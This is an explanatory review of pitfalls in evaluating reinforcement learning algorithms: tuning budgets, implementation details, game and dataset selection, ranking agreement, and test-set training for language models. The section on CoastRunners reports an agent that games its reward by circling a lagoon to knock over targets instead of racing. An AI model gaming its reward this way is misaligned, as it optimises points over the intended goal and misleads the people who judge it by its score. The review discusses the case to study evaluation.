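Omi and colleagues also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92 percent of the algorithm-dataset pairs. Testing one setting with many seeds can therefore give a precise score for a badly tuned algorithm.

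The 92 percent figure is partly due to the wide range of settings tested. Learning rates ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, and some settings performed very badly. Without the outliers, the figure was 83 percent. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting and the choice of seed mattered about equally.

Most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials. On continuous control, the algorithms' ranking took longer to settle than their scores did. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

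The final rankings also depend on how Omi and colleagues summarized each search. They averaged the best quarter of the settings, so an algorithm that works well with only a few settings gets a low score. This may have lowered CQL's scores, which were close to zero on several AntMaze datasets. Younis and colleagues got much higher scores with CQL on Minari's AntMaze data without retuning it. Omi and colleagues also got low scores with CQL's original code, so the reason for the difference remains unclear.

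### The same algorithm in different code

Two implementations of the same algorithm can produce different scores. Henderson and colleagues ran DDPG from three codebases with the same hyperparameters, made a similar comparison for TRPO, and found that the scores depended heavily on the code.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in PPO and found nine additions in its standard code that the paper introducing PPO barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code rescales observations and rewards, uses a particular method to set the network's initial weights, and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. Most of these additions would work equally well with TRPO, but the TRPO code that researchers compared with PPO lacked them.

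Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without the additions, using at least 80 agents for each score:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 18 percent on Walker2d, 23 percent on Hopper and 38 percent on Humanoid. When both algorithms have the additions used in standard PPO, PPO's lead shrinks to 8 percent on Walker2d and 2 percent on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 28 percent on Humanoid.

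Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The table supports this, but TRPO's lead on Humanoid may be partly due to extra tuning, because the researchers searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO. The Humanoid scores are also far below the almost 5,000 points an agent gets for standing still, so these agents were falling early.

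They also removed *clipping*, the feature of PPO that is supposed to keep each update small. On Walker2d, the version without clipping scored 2,867, which is 13 percent below full PPO, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On Humanoid, it scored 831. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes performance without clipping as indistinguishable from that of full PPO, which fits the Humanoid result but not the Walker2d one.

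The survey also cites a catalog of 37 implementation details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari. A paper that reports a score for "PPO" without publishing the code therefore leaves out much of what produced the score.

### A different order with more data

An algorithm that does well with 200 million frames may do poorly with 100,000 decisions. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) trained several descendants of DQN with both budgets. One of them, the 2016 *dueling* network, estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action. The others in the table below, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, learn how likely different amounts of future reward are, instead of only the average.

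These are their human-normalized scores after 100,000 decisions:

| Algorithm | Median over games | Mean over games |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 |

The dueling network is far ahead on Atari 100k when algorithms are ranked by median score. With 200 million frames, the leading algorithms had been those that learn distributions of returns. Many researchers had used such algorithms as their baselines for Atari 100k, assuming that an algorithm that was strong at the large budget would also be strong at the small one.

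Korkmaz gives a theoretical reason why the order can change. In a simplified setting without neural networks, the reward that a learner loses over K episodes, compared with the best policy, grows roughly as

d√K + √d × I × K

Here d is the size of the model and I is the error that remains because the model can't represent the values exactly. Suppose a simple model has d = 4 and I = 0.1, and a flexible one has d = 16 and I = 0.01. After 400 episodes, the formula gives a loss of 160 for the simple model and 336 for the flexible one. After 40,000 episodes, the losses are 8,800 and 4,800. The flexible model takes longer to learn but makes smaller errors in the long run.

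A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. DrQ builds on the dueling network and adds small random changes to the game images during training. Its developers reported a median score 82 percent higher than DER's. Korkmaz found that the dueling network alone came within 11 percent of DrQ's published score. The network also scored 15 percent higher than DrQ did in new runs by Agarwal and colleagues.

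However, C51 has a slightly higher mean score, which weakens the case for the dueling network. Part of the difference could also come from tuning. Korkmaz used the DrQ paper's hyperparameters for all the algorithms at the small budget. Those settings were chosen for an algorithm based on the dueling network, so they may suit that network better than they suit C51 or IQN.

### Which games and datasets are in the test

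Korkmaz also objects to how SimPLe's developers chose the 26 games of Atari 100k. They favored games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did well, so the selection may disadvantage other kinds of algorithms.

In Kielak's scores, the choice of games can decide whether the retuned Rainbow or SimPLe ranks higher. The retuned Rainbow scores higher on Bank Heist, Demon Attack, H.E.R.O., Kangaroo and Krull, while SimPLe scores higher on Assault, Boxing, Breakout, Pong and Q\*bert.

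Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games, using five seeds per game and the interquartile mean. The ranking changed greatly between subsets, even though Rainbow is an improved version of DQN. Castro therefore recommends analyzing each game separately and paying less attention to averages.

Omi and colleagues measured how often a random selection would change the winner. From their 57 continuous-control datasets, they drew 2,000 subsets of each of four sizes and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap:

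| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 datasets, the share fell to about 10 percent. These subsets are not unusually small. For example, the paper that introduced Decision Transformer (DT), one of the ten algorithms, tested it on 12 continuous-control datasets.

The leading algorithms were often close, so many of these changes may just reorder algorithms of nearly equal quality. Deliberate selection is a bigger worry. Omi and colleagues searched the random subsets and found one with 12 datasets that put ACT clearly first, one with 10 that favored DT and another with 12 that favored BCQ.

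### Measuring agreement between rankings

*Kendall's tau* measures how similar two complete rankings are:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, it can compare how four algorithms rank on two kinds of maze, using interquartile means from Omi and colleagues. One of the two is PointMaze, Minari's ball maze.

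| Algorithm | AntMaze score | Rank | PointMaze score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.878 | 1 | 0.183 | 3 |
| IQL | 0.570 | 2 | 0.178 | 4 |
| BCQ | 0.499 | 3 | 0.283 | 1 |
| Filtered cloning | 0.246 | 4 | 0.223 | 2 |

Four algorithms form six pairs. ACT is ahead of IQL in both mazes, and BCQ is ahead of filtered cloning in both. The other four pairs change order, so

τ = (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33

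The measure does not depend on the size of each difference. ACT leads IQL in PointMaze by only 0.005, far less than the uncertainty in either score, but that pair counts as much as any other.

Omi and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test whether rankings carry over between data from different sources. They divided the 57 datasets into five groups: recordings of people, agents trained by reinforcement learning, scripted controllers, policies that copy others, and trained agents guided by a planner. Across the ten pairs of groups, tau averaged 0.17 when algorithms were ranked by interquartile mean and 0.16 when they were ranked by optimality gap. An algorithm's rank on one kind of data therefore poorly predicts its rank on another.

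Much of this disagreement comes from the small size of the groups, four of which have between four and eight datasets. Random groups of the same sizes had an average tau of only about 0.26. The source of the data can explain at most the remaining difference, and even that could be due to the tasks, because data from different sources usually come from different tasks. All the scripted data come from PointMaze, all the planner-guided data come from AntMaze, and 28 of the 32 datasets from trained agents come from MuJoCo tasks.

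### Fairer tuning and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to give every algorithm the same number of tuning trials. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, and they want papers to report the range of settings searched and how the final one was chosen. Their experiments took about six GPU hours per policy. At that rate, comparing two algorithms on ten datasets with 50 trials each would take about 6,000 GPU hours.

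Giving every algorithm the same number of tuning trials can still be unfair, because some have more hyperparameters to tune. Omi and colleagues searched over six for ACT and twelve for VQ-BeT, both of which predict sequences of actions. Tuning offline algorithms in the simulator also gives researchers information that a real user may not have.

Another option is to require the same hyperparameters for all tasks, as DQN's developers did for their 49 Atari games. This rewards algorithms that work without much adjustment. But finding the best shared hyperparameters still takes a large search, and someone with only one task may prefer an algorithm that does better after tuning.

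Researchers can also tune on some tasks and test on others, as Bellemare and colleagues did. Castro recommends this but says it has become less common. Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for the final comparison, and the chosen settings may not suit the test tasks.

Omi and colleagues tested how well settings carry over. For each hyperparameter, they took the best 10 percent of trials from other environments and used the median value (or the most common choice, for settings that aren't numbers). They tried the resulting settings with six algorithms on 25 environments that they had left out:

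| Settings | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Default settings of a popular code library | 0.47 |
| Settings derived from other environments | 0.70 |
| Settings tuned on the test environment | 0.93 |

The derived settings gave half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new environment. One reason they didn't do better is that the most important hyperparameter often changes. For ACT, it is usually the learning rate, but on some datasets it is the number of planned actions the agent carries out before planning again.

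### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

Researchers can plot an algorithm's score against the value of a single hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a fairly flat curve means the algorithm is insensitive to that hyperparameter, while a large change in score within a narrow range of values means a good value may be hard to find.

Adkins and colleagues extend this idea to many hyperparameters and tasks. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as

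sensitivity = average score when tuned for each task − best average score with one shared setting

Suppose that an algorithm has three possible settings and these normalized scores on two tasks:

| Setting | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

With separate tuning for each task, HalfCheetah uses setting A and Swimmer uses setting C, for an average score of 0.95. The best single setting for both tasks is B, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.20.

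They applied this measure to PPO and six variants that rescale different quantities during training. For each algorithm, they tested 625 combinations of four hyperparameters, running each combination 200 times on each of five MuJoCo-style tasks. The 4.3 million runs took about 4.5 years of GPU time, much less than Omi and colleagues' study, because the simulation and training ran entirely on GPUs.

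No variant both improved the tuned score and reduced sensitivity. Three variants rescale the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. All three raised the tuned score, but in two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score did. By the definition above, those two rank above plain PPO when tuned for each task but below it when every task uses the same setting.

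Two algorithms with the same sensitivity can need different amounts of tuning, because one may have a single difficult hyperparameter and the other a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also count how many hyperparameters a user has to tune for each task to reach 95 percent of the fully tuned score. Some variants of PPO needed only three of the four hyperparameters tuned, while others kept improving with each additional one.

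Both measures depend on the chosen tasks. When Adkins and colleagues left out one task at a time, the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. But they warn that a researcher could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks where every setting does well.

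## Whether a higher score predicts success on other problems

Papers that introduce a reinforcement learning algorithm usually report that it outscored earlier ones on a benchmark. Castro points out that this comparison carries an implication: the algorithm will also do better on other problems that people care about. The implication holds only if

- the benchmark's tasks resemble the problems where someone will use the algorithm
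- a higher score reflects more of the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure
- the hyperparameters, code and training budget behind the score also suit the new problem

### Which algorithm won, and why

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that benchmarks can show which algorithm scored higher but not why. The reason affects whether the algorithm will work on a new problem. An algorithm that won because it explores better should help wherever rewards are rare, but one that won because its learning rate happened to suit the test games may not help anywhere else.

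In a survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, 131 (91 percent) compared algorithms on benchmarks, and only 51 (35 percent) included an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works.

Their other objection is the amount of computation required. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, such as cart pole and small grid mazes. They then drew small samples from these runs to imitate ordinary studies, and concluded that researchers shouldn't trust bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs per task. When they weighted the tasks so that no algorithm could win through a favorable weighting, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs. At five days per run, 100 runs on each of 57 Atari games would occupy one graphics processor for 78 years.

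The figure of 1,000 runs is far higher than the five to ten runs per game that Agarwal and colleagues found sufficient for a combined Atari score. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and they used the mean instead of the interquartile mean. They also treated two algorithms as tied whenever their intervals overlapped, which makes their figure pessimistic. An algorithm that leads on every task needs far fewer runs.

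### An experiment in four rooms

Jordan and colleagues want more of what they call *scientific testing*, which starts with a question about how an algorithm works. One of their examples concerns a common way to encourage exploration, which pays the agent extra for actions it has rarely tried:

reward = task reward + β / √n

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that position, and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent moves through a maze of four rooms with two goals. One is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and the other is 17 steps away and gives a reward of 10. An agent that finds the near goal first may never look for the larger reward.

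Across six values of β from 0 to 5, larger values made the agent spread its visits more widely, although the effect faded as the bonuses shrank. The agent kept returning to the near goal when β was too small, and at 5 it practically ignored both goals until the bonuses had worn off.

The formula explains the second result. With β at 5, the first try of any action earns a bonus of 5, as much as reaching the near goal, and the 25th try still earns 1. With β at 0.3, the first try earns 0.3. A good value of β therefore depends on the size of the task's rewards. Someone who moves the method to a task with rewards in the hundreds now knows to adjust β, which they could not have learned from a benchmark score for one hand-tuned value.

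The maze is small enough for the agent to count its visits in a table. An Atari agent rarely sees the same screen twice, so a neural network has to estimate how new a screen is, and the method could fail there just because that estimate is poor. Jordan and colleagues recommend studying the two parts separately and keeping benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment.

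Scientific tests can also take little compute. If researchers can complete only one long training run, Jordan and colleagues suggest that they pause it, switch the exploration method, train briefly, measure the effect and then restore the paused agent.

### Castro's case for understanding over ranking

Castro supports this kind of testing and adds that papers should state what counts as the state, the actions, the starting distribution and the end of an episode. Researchers define algorithms for a mathematical decision process but test them on software, and Castro's DQN experiments showed that software choices such as the frame skip change that process.

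If an algorithm's proof assumes that the agent sees the full state, a high Atari score doesn't confirm that the proof explains the result, because four stacked Atari frames don't always contain the full state. An engineer can then ask whether a new problem is closer to the proof's assumptions or to Atari.

Castro also recommends reading results game by game and asking which games improved, what those games have in common, whether earlier papers found gains on the same ones, and whether the gains persist when the hyperparameters change. If an algorithm improves mainly on games where points are rare, that is useful to someone with a similar problem, but an average over all games wouldn't show it.

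Results for single games are noisy, and Castro's experiments used only five runs per game. Anyone who looks through 57 games will also find some pattern by chance. A pattern found this way is best treated as a hypothesis to test on other games.

### The boat that never finished the race

A benchmark can also score the wrong thing. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

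The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each loop so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. Its score alone would make it look better than humans at racing.

Whether the score is misleading depends on what it is used to show. The agent was good at collecting points, so its score is fair evidence that the algorithm maximizes reward but no evidence that it can learn to race. Counting completed laps or watching a few episodes would have revealed the difference between collecting points and racing.

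The example also weakens one of Castro's arguments for Atari. Castro prefers games that professionals designed for people, partly because researchers who build their own tasks may write faulty rewards. Like the Atari games, CoastRunners was not built for reinforcement learning research, but its points still did not match its purpose.

### From Atari to balloons and language models

Shared benchmarks have made much of this criticism possible. Kielak, like van Hasselt and colleagues, challenged SimPLe's lead by running a retuned Rainbow on the same 26 games. Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the same emulator and showed that the Brute relied on memorization.

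Algorithms developed on benchmarks have also reached practical use. Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet access from high-altitude balloons. The balloons couldn't steer, but they could rise or sink to catch winds blowing in different directions. Loon aimed to keep each balloon within 50 kilometers of a ground station.

Loon trained a balloon controller with QR-DQN, a descendant of DQN that its developers had tested on Atari. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, it outperformed Loon's previous controller. According to *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), balloons with this kind of controller stayed within range about 55 percent of the time. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that, as far as the company knew, this was the first use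 of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system.

Besides an algorithm from a benchmark, the success took more than a month of training in Loon's own detailed simulator, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It is also unclear whether another approach would have done better. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely compared learned balloon controllers with other methods, such as those that plan ahead using a model of the winds.

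The most widely used example is PPO, which its developers tested on MuJoCo tasks and Atari games and which became a standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback. A variant called GRPO, common for training models to reason, has the model write several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In both cases, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text, so the problem has little in common with controlling a simulated robot in MuJoCo.

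In robotics, Luo and colleagues highlight RoboBallet, which coordinates up to eight robot arms working on 40 tasks in a shared space. It trained in simulation and could handle new layouts without further training. Its network represents the robots, tasks and obstacles as a connected graph, so the learning algorithm only partly explains its success.

Castro lists ten deployed systems, including ones that match drivers with riders at Lyft and manage inventory at Amazon, and says that most or all of them needed a team of experts. The list shows that algorithms from benchmark research can be useful, but not how often they fail, because such lists rarely include failed projects. It also doesn't show that the algorithm with the highest benchmark score would be the best choice in practice.

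Testing whether a higher benchmark score predicts success on a real problem would require running the same algorithms on both and comparing the rankings. Raffin and colleagues did this on a small scale with their four-legged robot, and the order of SAC and the oscillators reversed.

### The move toward language

Whether a benchmark resembles the target problem also depends on what people want to use reinforcement learning for, which has changed. Luo and colleagues analyzed 2,183 papers on reinforcement learning environments and found rapid growth in environments where a language model solves math problems, browses websites or fixes software.

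The mix has also changed outside language-model research. Games fell from 12.6 percent in 2015–2019 to 3.0 percent since 2020, and robotics fell from 30.4 to 15.9 percent. Optimization and operations, which include planning deliveries and managing power grids, now make up 48.6 percent.

The survey looked for papers that introduce or evaluate environments and filtered out most papers about algorithms, where Atari scores usually appear, so these figures don't show that researchers have stopped using Atari. Luo and colleagues ran an extra search for language-model papers, which may exaggerate the growth of that area. They used a language model to classify most of the papers and checked a 5 percent sample.

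The shift still makes the old benchmarks less representative. A HalfCheetah score is little help in predicting how well an algorithm will plan deliveries. Castro answers that language models rest on decades of research that was not aimed at them, and PPO's history supports this. PPO's success is evidence for studying algorithms on simple tasks, but it does not show that small differences in their scores can be trusted.

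### Training on the test questions

Language benchmarks have their own problem with generalization. They normally keep the test questions separate from the training questions, so that a model can't succeed by memorizing answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested whether this separation makes any difference. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another directly on the test questions, then scored both on the test questions. They define the *oracle performance gap* as

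gap = (score after test-question training − score after training-question training) / score after test-question training

They did this with GRPO and with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. These are the percentages of correct answers for a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO, training questions | GRPO, test questions | Supervised, training questions | Supervised, test questions |
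|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

The gap is below 1 percent on all four benchmarks with GRPO, compared with about 5 to 36 percent with supervised training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalization from fitting familiar patterns.

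The data also fit a more favorable explanation, that GRPO taught the model skills that carry over fully to new questions of the same kind. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern after training models on half of the MATH500 questions without their answers. The models scored almost the same on both halves, which the paper treats as evidence against overfitting.

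Even after training on the test questions, the model got 26 percent of MATH wrong, so a better algorithm could still score higher. A small gap therefore does not mean that the benchmark is saturated. The contrast with supervised training is also less informative than it looks, because supervised training on the training questions lowered the model's scores on every benchmark.

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence from their other tests. They trained models on 2,000 similar problems, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each set less like the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. That loss is only two problems out of 80, but the gain shrank steadily across the sets, and a smaller model showed the same trend.

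Chen and colleagues also rewrote math problems to include a false rule, such as a different order of operations, and told the models to follow it. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 percent on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on the rewritten ones. They don't give the untrained model's score on these problems, so the drop may have nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

Luo and colleagues cite a clearer case of harm, in which training a model on both math and logic puzzles cut its coding performance by about 23 percent.

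### What the result means for games and robots

Atari and MuJoCo agents normally train and test on the same task, with no separate test set, so Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show whether these benchmarks can distinguish good algorithms from better ones.

The method is more relevant to benchmarks that test agents on situations excluded from training, such as new levels in Procgen or new arrangements of objects in ML1. Researchers could train one agent on the training levels and another on the test levels, then compare their scores on the test levels. If the two scored the same, the training levels would have been enough to learn everything needed for the test levels.

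The "lazy enemy" version of Pong allows a similar comparison. PPO agents trained on the original game scored almost 31 points lower on this version than agents trained on it from the start, a much larger gap than the near-zero ones in the language experiments. But Delfosse and colleagues deliberately changed the opponent's behavior, while the training and test questions in a language benchmark are usually of the same kind. A fairer comparison would use randomly chosen levels of a single game.
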